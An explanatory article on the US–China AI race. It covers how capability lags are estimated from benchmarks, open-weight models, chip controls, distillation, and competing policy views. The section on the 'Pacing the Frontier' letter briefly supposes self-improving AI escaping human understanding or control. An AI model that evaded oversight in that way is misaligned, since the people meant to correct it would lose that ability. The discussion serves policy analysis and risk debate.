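# The AI race between states: how capability gaps are estimated, whether parity targets are credible, and what racing does to safety

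## What it means for one country's AI to be behind another's

The AI race between states is the competition among governments, above all those of the United States and China, over which country has the most capable artificial intelligence and by how much. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model is a trained computer program. Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

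The frontier moves quickly. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 from the American company Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell because American companies had released newer models.

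Governments act on their beliefs about the size of this gap. The United States restricts which chips China may buy, and in July 2026 President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). But nobody can observe the gap directly, and people who quote a figure for it often mean quite different things.

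### Who builds frontier AI

Companies build the models in the AI race between states, and governments supply or deny the chips, money, contracts and tolerable rules those companies need. The US government does not own Anthropic or OpenAI, but it decides whether Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips, may sell its best ones to a Chinese customer. A joint report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese developers give their models away as part of a deliberate national strategy backed by state policy and capital, though this is the judgement of legislators in the rival country.

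Chinese developers also operate as ordinary businesses. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, in Beijing in 2019. The company earned $105 million in revenue in 2025 and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. These details come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models.

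Companies and their governments can want different things. In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly weighing a ban on Chinese models, most of which anyone can download. That month twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on downloadable models in general. The episode comes up in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

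"The American lead" means the distance between the best model from any American company and the best from any Chinese one. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading companies in America and a changing group of dozens in China. The American three are usually Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though by September 2026 Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also had models that ranked above Kimi K3. The Chinese companies that appear most often are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai with its GLM models, and the e-commerce group Alibaba with its Qwen models.

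Only the United States and China have AI programmes near the frontier, and China has never led. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, found that every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States.

Other countries are further behind or hard to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so Epoch AI lists its models under both countries. Mistral Medium 3, from the French company Mistral AI, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025. That was about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the previous October, and 12 points below an OpenAI model released three weeks earlier. LG and Naver in South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Sber and Yandex in Russia also develop models, but none of them has had the most capable model.

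### Three things called "the gap"

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which models are scored. The tasks can be exam questions, faults in real software, or something more elaborate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, has a benchmark called "The Last Ones", in which a model must work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

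Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, each have one leading AI company. In June a tester runs both companies' best models on the same 100 programming tasks. Northland's model solves 80 and Southland's solves 70. The score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same tests at the same date, which here is ten points.

The tester then checks Northland's older models and finds that the one from the previous December solved 70. Southland reached in June the level Northland had reached in December, so the time lag is six months.

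Southland is ahead in the use of AI. Its hospitals, tax offices and army supply depots all use its weaker model, while Northland's army is still arguing over a contract. A newspaper could report any of these findings as "the gap", even though they differ on which country is ahead.

The score gap and the time lag need not change together either. If Northland had progressed more slowly, it might have first solved 70 tasks two years ago, and the same ten-point gap would mean a two-year lag. On an easy test both models would score in the high nineties whatever the lag. Two different figures from the spring of 2026 can therefore both be right. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A few weeks later CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek's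 newest model, V4 Pro, trailed the frontier by about eight months. The two figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the first would get a very different idea of the race. China Daily, a state newspaper, gave the score gap in October as "around 3 percent" and called it the lowest on record in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

For policy purposes, parity means a time lag of about zero on the capabilities that matter for the purpose in question. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3 came out, cited, among other evidence, the model's win over Claude Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding, which is roughly building the parts of a website that visitors see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according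 to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But British and American government testers tried the model on hacking tasks in the week after its release, and in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) they placed it "significantly below" the best American models. Kimi K3 is therefore at parity or better for someone who wants web pages, but still behind for a defence ministry worried about cyberattacks.

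Differences in use are harder to measure, and the evidence on them is patchier. When CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models, it found them behind American ones on adoption, performance, cost and security. By November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee was reporting that American businesses widely used Chinese models, and that much of this use was hard to track. DW describes wide deployment within China across companies, government services and consumer devices.

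A country's armed forces may use AI much less than its models' abilities would allow. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, judged that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that high energy consumption and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment. A Chinese translation of its report appears in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). If that is right, comparing test scores would overstate what the Chinese armed forces can do with AI today.

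### Open models, compute and distillation

Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer. Developers can monitor a closed model, cut off abusive customers or withdraw the model, but UK AISI points out that they permanently lose these options once copies of the weights are in circulation.

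The open–closed gap and the China–US gap are different measures, even though most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. For example, Epoch AI lists an open model from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b, August 2025) and a closed one from Alibaba (Qwen3-Max, September 2025). Its figures for the two gaps also cover different periods. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. These figures don't show that China has halved its lag, because they compare different groups of models.

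Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. It comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres, and is the input to AI that governments find easiest to deny one another. Models with free weights still need compute to run. As McGuire notes in the CFR interview, Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop and has to run on advanced chips that come almost entirely from American firms.

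A country's compute is a clue to what its companies can build, though a rough one. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Grok 4, which Musk's company released in July 2025, took about a hundred times as much computation as training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out four months later. The two scored 147 and 145 on the index. (Epoch AI itself labels the Grok estimate speculative.)

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model hundreds of thousands or even millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Beijing called such accusations baseless. Giulia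 Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that Kimi K3 owed much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

Although the amount of distillation is disputed, it matters to any estimate of the lag, because copying helps a follower stay close behind a leader but offers no obvious way to overtake it. The lag could also grow if the copying stopped. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could slip up to nine months behind, and names chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

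### Who does the testing

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Department of Commerce. UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, with a focus on national security and public safety. The openness of Chinese models makes them easier for these bodies to test. To evaluate Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on servers it controlled. It accessed the American models through cloud services, and for the capability tests it used versions with some of their safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower the scores.

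Neither body can run a model it cannot obtain, so their results omit any system a Chinese company keeps in-house. CAISI is also part of one of the two governments in the race. This is a good reason to read its numbers beside those of UK AISI and private groups such as Epoch AI, though it does not make CAISI's numbers wrong.

### A short chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national AI plan that aims for world leadership by 2030.
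- October 2022: The US Department of Commerce restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a model cheaper than its American equivalents, and share prices fall around the world.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 and, eleven days later, posts its weights for anyone to download.
- September 2026: Trump hosts the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, and the two governments agree on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

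Estimates of China's lag published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks (a Flanders-China headline) to twelve months (the top of the CNAS range, as reported by Huxiu). Estimates based on direct testing by UK AISI and CAISI fall between four and eight months.

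## Four views of the race and where they disagree

Chris McGuire, Jake Sullivan, David Sacks and Kai-Fu Lee all put the American lead in 2026 at between six months and a year, but they disagree about much else. McGuire would cut China off from American computing power. Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, attributes the lead to chips but warns against giving up safety to keep it. Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", thinks that if America loses, heavy regulation will be the cause. Lee, a former president of Google China, thinks Americans have misread Chinese companies' goals.

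Most of the public argument falls under four views: that the United States should protect a modest lead, that the lead has almost gone, that the two countries want different things, and that racing is itself the main danger. Many people hold more than one.

### Protecting a half-year lead

In his interview with CFR of 31 July 2026, McGuire argued that Kimi K3 showed China's dependence as much as its skill. He said China was managing to stay six to eight months behind, but was relying more on American technology to do even that. The White House had said that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American companies.

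McGuire argues for denying China compute because distillation, or copying a rival's outputs, lets a company skip only part of the training process. He doubts that the United States can stop distillation entirely, but a company that uses it must still do the rest of the training itself and then run the model for customers around the world. Both require advanced chips, for which China still relies heavily on American firms, so Washington can hinder Chinese companies by restricting chips. McGuire also worries that American companies will struggle to justify spending billions of dollars on training if competitors can copy the result for nothing.

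Sullivan gave a similar estimate, "six months or so", at a Harvard forum on 5 October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He said that smuggling and remote access had given China a far larger share of computing power than its own factories could supply. If so, the United States could widen its lead by enforcing its existing rules. But Sullivan said that perhaps the most important race was to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each side is so intent on winning that neither takes precautions. Ylli Bajraktari, who also spoke at the forum and runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, was gloomier. He called the race increasingly "neck and neck" and wanted the United States and its allies to build a common set of technologies.

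Some people in this camp believe the stakes are enormous. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, predicted that whoever has the best models on the best infrastructure will probably "win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". He called compute the most important input. For a lead of half a year to matter that much, it seems an early advantage would have to compound. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a narrower claim on CNN on 6 December. In Prokerala's *Pottinger* (2026), he puts the lag at about seven months, the figure he usually hears, and says it is so short because of American-designed chips.

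Administration officials tend to describe the lead as large but in danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is "trailing substantially", but in June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to a news report on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*. Trump told reporters on 27 July, eleven days after Kimi K3 came out, that America was leading "substantially", IANS reported in *US Ahead of China in AI* (2026).

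Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that America's lead was "comfortable" in 2020 but that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. He proposed exporting American chips, algorithms and applications together so that other countries would build on them, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025). By July 2026 he was also calling covert, large-scale distillation "unacceptable" while defending open models and ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He wants to sell American technology to most of the world and stop China from taking it, which is a broader programme than McGuire's.

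The camp splits over regulation at home. In June, Sacks estimated that America was only six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). After Kimi K3's release, he complained about bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote in a post that Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes. Sullivan sees a similar gap but wants guardrails, which he thinks could help innovation by giving a sceptical public a reason to trust it.

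Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, objected to one of the restrictions under discussion, telling Axios in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that Chinese open models were excellent and that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so Huang had a commercial interest in their use. His objection doesn't answer McGuire's main argument, because a government could let its own companies use Chinese models and still refuse to sell China the chips to train them.

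### A gap that has closed, or won't hold still

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes the strongest claim that the lead has gone. It says the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", and that the two countries' models have traded places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. The report draws on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Alibaba and DeepSeek were in Arena's top tier with Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. The report concludes that companies this close together will have to compete on cost, reliability and performance in particular fields.

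No Chinese model led Epoch AI's combined index at any point in 2025. The Stanford claim may therefore hold when models are compared by which answers people prefer, but not when they are compared by the hardest tasks they can do.

The press went further in July. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. He writes that the lead then fell to months and, with new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as his article discloses. After Kimi K3 slid down the rankings that summer, a lead of weeks no longer looked like a good estimate.

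That reversal supports a more careful version of the same view, which is that the gap changes too much to base policy on. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University (a different Sacks) told the Associated Press in September that the gap was "narrow and fragile". The day after Kimi K3's release, Axios wrote that even if American companies pulled ahead again, China had shown it could catch up quickly. A chip rule can take years to have its full effect, and the gap could open and close more than once in that time. Even Ryan Fedasiuk, whose report declared that China had caught up, told Chow that he didn't think anybody "truly knows what's going on".

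Some of the evidence for near-parity comes from Chinese developers, who have products to sell. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 performs about as well as the best American models, and Alibaba described its Qwen3.8-Max as a challenger to Claude Fable and GPT. China Daily claims that a wider group of Chinese companies now matches DeepSeek's advances; if so, China's position no longer depends on one laboratory.

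Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), disagrees with his compatriots. Early in 2026 he warned that the gap "may in fact be widening", because American companies had many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. His warning is more persuasive than most because it went against his company's interest in looking strong, though he could not have seen the unreleased models either.

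Kai-Fu Lee fits this camp only partly. He told Fortune in November 2026 that Chinese open models were six to twelve months behind those of the biggest American companies, a longer range than McGuire's. *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents him as a believer in fast Chinese catch-up because of the trend he sees. Lee says American chip restrictions shaped a strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources, but he also says that thrift comes naturally to Chinese companies and that export controls are not the main reason for it. If Chinese companies would have economised anyway, the controls did less to create this competition than his first claim implies.

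People who think America has lost its lead, or soon will, disagree about policy. Some want American companies to win customers abroad before Chinese companies do. Others want to prepare defences for a China with models as good as America's. But they agree that a government shouldn't plan on being ahead.

### Two countries with different goals

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, testified on 16 April 2026 at a House committee hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers wanted AI to speed up manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services, and were not trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.

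Chan granted that Chinese models trailed by several months or more, and that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the race were only about compute and AGI. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But he said China was more focused on several other races.

One of these is efficiency. Chinese developers favour models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, which makes a large model cheaper to run. They also compete for users by giving away model weights, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China also competes in physical uses of AI, where it can draw on its factories and electronics suppliers. The robot maker Unitree said it had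 built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a major priority in China's latest Five-Year Plan.

In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (23 June 2026), Chan said that the word "race" "flattens everything". He described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it believes deeply in AI but doesn't see AGI as the prize. Another guest, David Edelman, a cyber diplomat under President Obama, did not much care whether America's lead was three months or eighteen. He thought power lay in spreading AI through the economy, and he had seen something similar with 5G mobile networks, which the United States rolled out on a large scale even as its national security officials despaired at depending on hardware made elsewhere.

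Chan therefore proposes a less dramatic policy than McGuire's. He would use export controls to keep American technology from the Chinese armed forces and to preserve an edge in frontier models, but he calls them "partial solutions". The controls slow Chinese companies in the near term, but they have also pushed Beijing to build a chip industry that American controls can't reach, and Chan thinks this may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. He would put most of Washington's effort into American AI.

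A sceptic can reply that China has settled for cheap, widely used models because it lacks the chips for anything else. Chan partly agrees. His *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) attributes the difference to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy, and he told Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. While the chip shortage lasts, it is hard to tell how far China's focus reflects preference. If the shortage is the main reason, selling China more chips might also make its goals more ambitious.

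Different goals can still produce rivalry. Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, looked at many of the same facts as Chan. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese open models helps developers improve them, and the improvements attract more users. She treats this as a way for China to reinforce its industrial dominance. On her reading, China has a strategy for winning that Americans could miss if they watch only the frontier.

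Lee doubts that the government has such a strategy. He told Fortune that Chinese companies "just want to serve their investors" and that market competition led them toward open models. But some of those investors have ties to the state. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a count of more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025 that included state-linked investors.

Edelman also complained that people in America often use the race to justify policies they want for other reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the examples of Palantir and Scale AI, which sell to the armed forces. Both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won lucrative contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies' financial interest is a reason to check what they said about China, but it doesn't make them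 wrong. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more firmly rooted in Chinese policy than in American policy, which is hard to reconcile with Chan's account.

The word "race" is hard to give up. After Kimi K3 came out, Chan told listeners in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* that the US-China contest was arguably a bigger AI race than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The race itself as the danger

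On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees argue roughly that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society might need to buy time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools for slowing down together.

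The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes a request for the means to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". A person could sign and still think the United States should move as fast as it can today.

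The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By one estimate that Mowshowitz quotes, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI workforce. Because so few staff signed, the letter is better evidence of what senior researchers fear than of what AI workers in general believe.

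Several signatories also made their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which no one would stop alone, so people had to coordinate to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll feared an international race to the bottom that no nation would win. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, was less sure that a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. He added that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China.

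Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20 per cent or above 90 per cent. Engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge would close it at once. Soares does not believe that security measures or oversight could contain machines able to improve themselves, so he sees little use in buying time to develop such safeguards. He thinks it hardly matters which country wins, because the winner would not control what it had built.

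The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, calls this "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes Chinese leaders as open to sharing what they have learned, and blames the American race narrative for making cooperation unthinkable in Washington. Sullivan is more cautious. In October he did not think China was ready for an agreement on the pace of frontier AI development, but he expected the two governments to need some kind of diplomacy before long.

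Chinese officials do worry about AI, but two anxious governments could still want quite different agreements. Edelman told Brookings (2026) in July that "mutual anxiety" about national security seemed to unite the two countries. He had in mind an unintended war, perhaps started by an accident involving an AI-equipped weapon and made worse by too little time to talk. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, also published a warning in September, but his concerns included hostile forces using AI against China's political system, deepfake rumours and cyberattacks. Gao and Soares fear losing control of AI altogether.

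### People who hold two views at once

Anthropic wants to extend the American lead and to be able to slow frontier AI development. In mid-July 2026 it urged tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, as Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Its chief executive, Amodei, then published a warning about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than America's. Less than two weeks after the call for tighter controls, he signed the pacing letter and the company endorsed it.

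These positions are compatible if a lead gives the leading country some room to slow down or some leverage over its rival, but less so if chip controls make Beijing less willing to bargain. Edelman wondered on the June podcast whether American restrictions had helped China's economic nationalists gain influence, and said we may never know.

OpenAI holds a different combination of positions. It signed the July letter against early restrictions on open-weight models and within days endorsed the call for tools to pace frontier AI development. An agreement on pacing would have to address open-weight models before their release.

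Chan partly agrees with those who want to protect a lead. He dislikes the idea of one big race but wants America to stay ahead in cyber capabilities, because China might otherwise be the first to have a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and could try it out on American defences. Beijing's position is also mixed. Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, but also for a global framework to govern AI's risks.

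### What they disagree about

Six questions of fact and judgement divide these people, and the answers do not all favour the same camp.

- How large is the lag? A very short lag would undermine the case for relying on a lead, but a long one would not by itself show that denying compute is what keeps China behind.
- What do public tests miss? Tang thinks unreleased American models hide a larger gap. Chan thinks a comparison of the best models leaves out China's strength in factories and robots.
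- How good are intelligence estimates? Governments may know about systems that outside testers have never seen, or may only think they do. Nobody listening to Trump or Bessent say "substantially" could tell whether a classified assessment lay behind the word.
- What do China's targets mean? Chan reads the 2017 national plan as a programme to put AI to work across the economy, while others in Washington read it as a bid for supremacy.
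- Does racing cut safety? The signatories of the pacing letter say that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down. Sacks thinks the greater danger is a government that regulates out of fear.
- What can a lead buy? For Alperovitch it could decide the century, and for Chan it protects American computer networks. Someone who supports both chip controls and pacing needs it to buy time for safety work. Soares would say that it buys very little, since being first to build something uncontrollable is no advantage.

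## How test scores are turned into months of lag

In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It estimated how capable each AI model was from a record of which test questions each had solved, plotted the estimates against release dates, and looked for the date when American models had been about as capable as DeepSeek's. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and most of the dispute is about which questions to include, because the same model was only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report.

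### From right and wrong answers to a score

CAISI uses an approach inspired by Item Response Theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Questions that strong students miss are probably hard, and students who answer them correctly are probably strong. The method can compare students who took different exams, which CAISI needs because its 35 models did not all take the same 16 benchmarks.

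In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ (theta) and each task has a difficulty δ (delta). The model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If an AI system's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 per cent. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if two units higher, 88 per cent. Statisticians call this a one-parameter model because tasks differ only in difficulty.

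The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a task 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. The odds equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels δ, so the ratio is the same however hard the task is.

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. CAISI weights five domains equally (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weights the benchmarks within each domain equally. Otherwise a benchmark with 489 programming problems would far outweigh one with 30 mathematics problems. CAISI then converts ability into points, on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

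On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1 and it solves the task about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 solves an easier task 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 99 per cent of the time. If V4 solves a harder task 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 61 per cent of the time. The same difference in ability can therefore look like a 9-point gap on an easy test and a 51-point gap on a hard one.

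### From a score to a date

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. For each country, it fits a straight line through the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, in months, and the 460 points are the vertical distance.

V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI found that the American trend line was also roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

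CAISI gives V4's score a margin of error of 28 points either way, at 95 per cent confidence. American models climbed from about V4's level to GPT-5.5's in eight and a half months, or about 54 points a month, so 28 points equals about half a month of progress. tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025, read off CAISI's chart, which implies that Chinese models climbed more slowly, at about 43 points a month up to V4. At that pace, the margin of error is still only about two-thirds of a month.

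But this margin covers only sampling error on the tests CAISI chose. DeepSeek's technical report used a different set, on which V4 looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. Changing the tests therefore moved the estimate by six months, about twelve times the sampling error.

CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad. But its scores show how much the estimated lag depends on a few of the tests (all figures are percentages).

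| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79 | no score | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (faults in real software) | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 87 | 90 |
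| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 92 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 33 to 39 percentage points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and the abstract puzzles, but by no more than 7 on the other six tests. Hacking and abstract reasoning are separate domains, each measured by a single test. If CAISI's weights apply to these nine tests as described, the three with large gaps carry half the total weight. V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only a sample of the challenges and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

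Eight months may still be the right estimate for a government worried about cyberattacks, which has good reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight. But an employer who wanted help with science and mathematics could reasonably drop the hacking and abstract reasoning tests, and would probably get a much shorter lag from the same data.

### Estimates since May

CAISI, UK AISI and private researchers have all published newer estimates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 compared Kimi K3's lag on two popular indexes. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The newest evaluation is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

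| Source | Model and subject | Comparable model or level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | Between two American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
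| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's general index | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | Earlier closed frontier | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, long simulated attacks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 4 |

UK AISI and Barry measure the gap between open and closed models. Because the open models in the table are all Chinese and the named closed ones are all American, the figures are also a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States.

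CAISI's overall estimate of the lag fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2, but the tests also changed. The July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the three tests on which V4 had done worst, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from known software flaws. Some of the two-month improvement could come from these changes.

UK AISI's July estimate is a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. Its short tasks are 70 problems in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws, and each model gets five attempts at each. Only eight are at the level of someone with ten years' experience, so the test can do little to distinguish the best models from each other. The long attacks are closer to real hacking, but UK AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.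 It also can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

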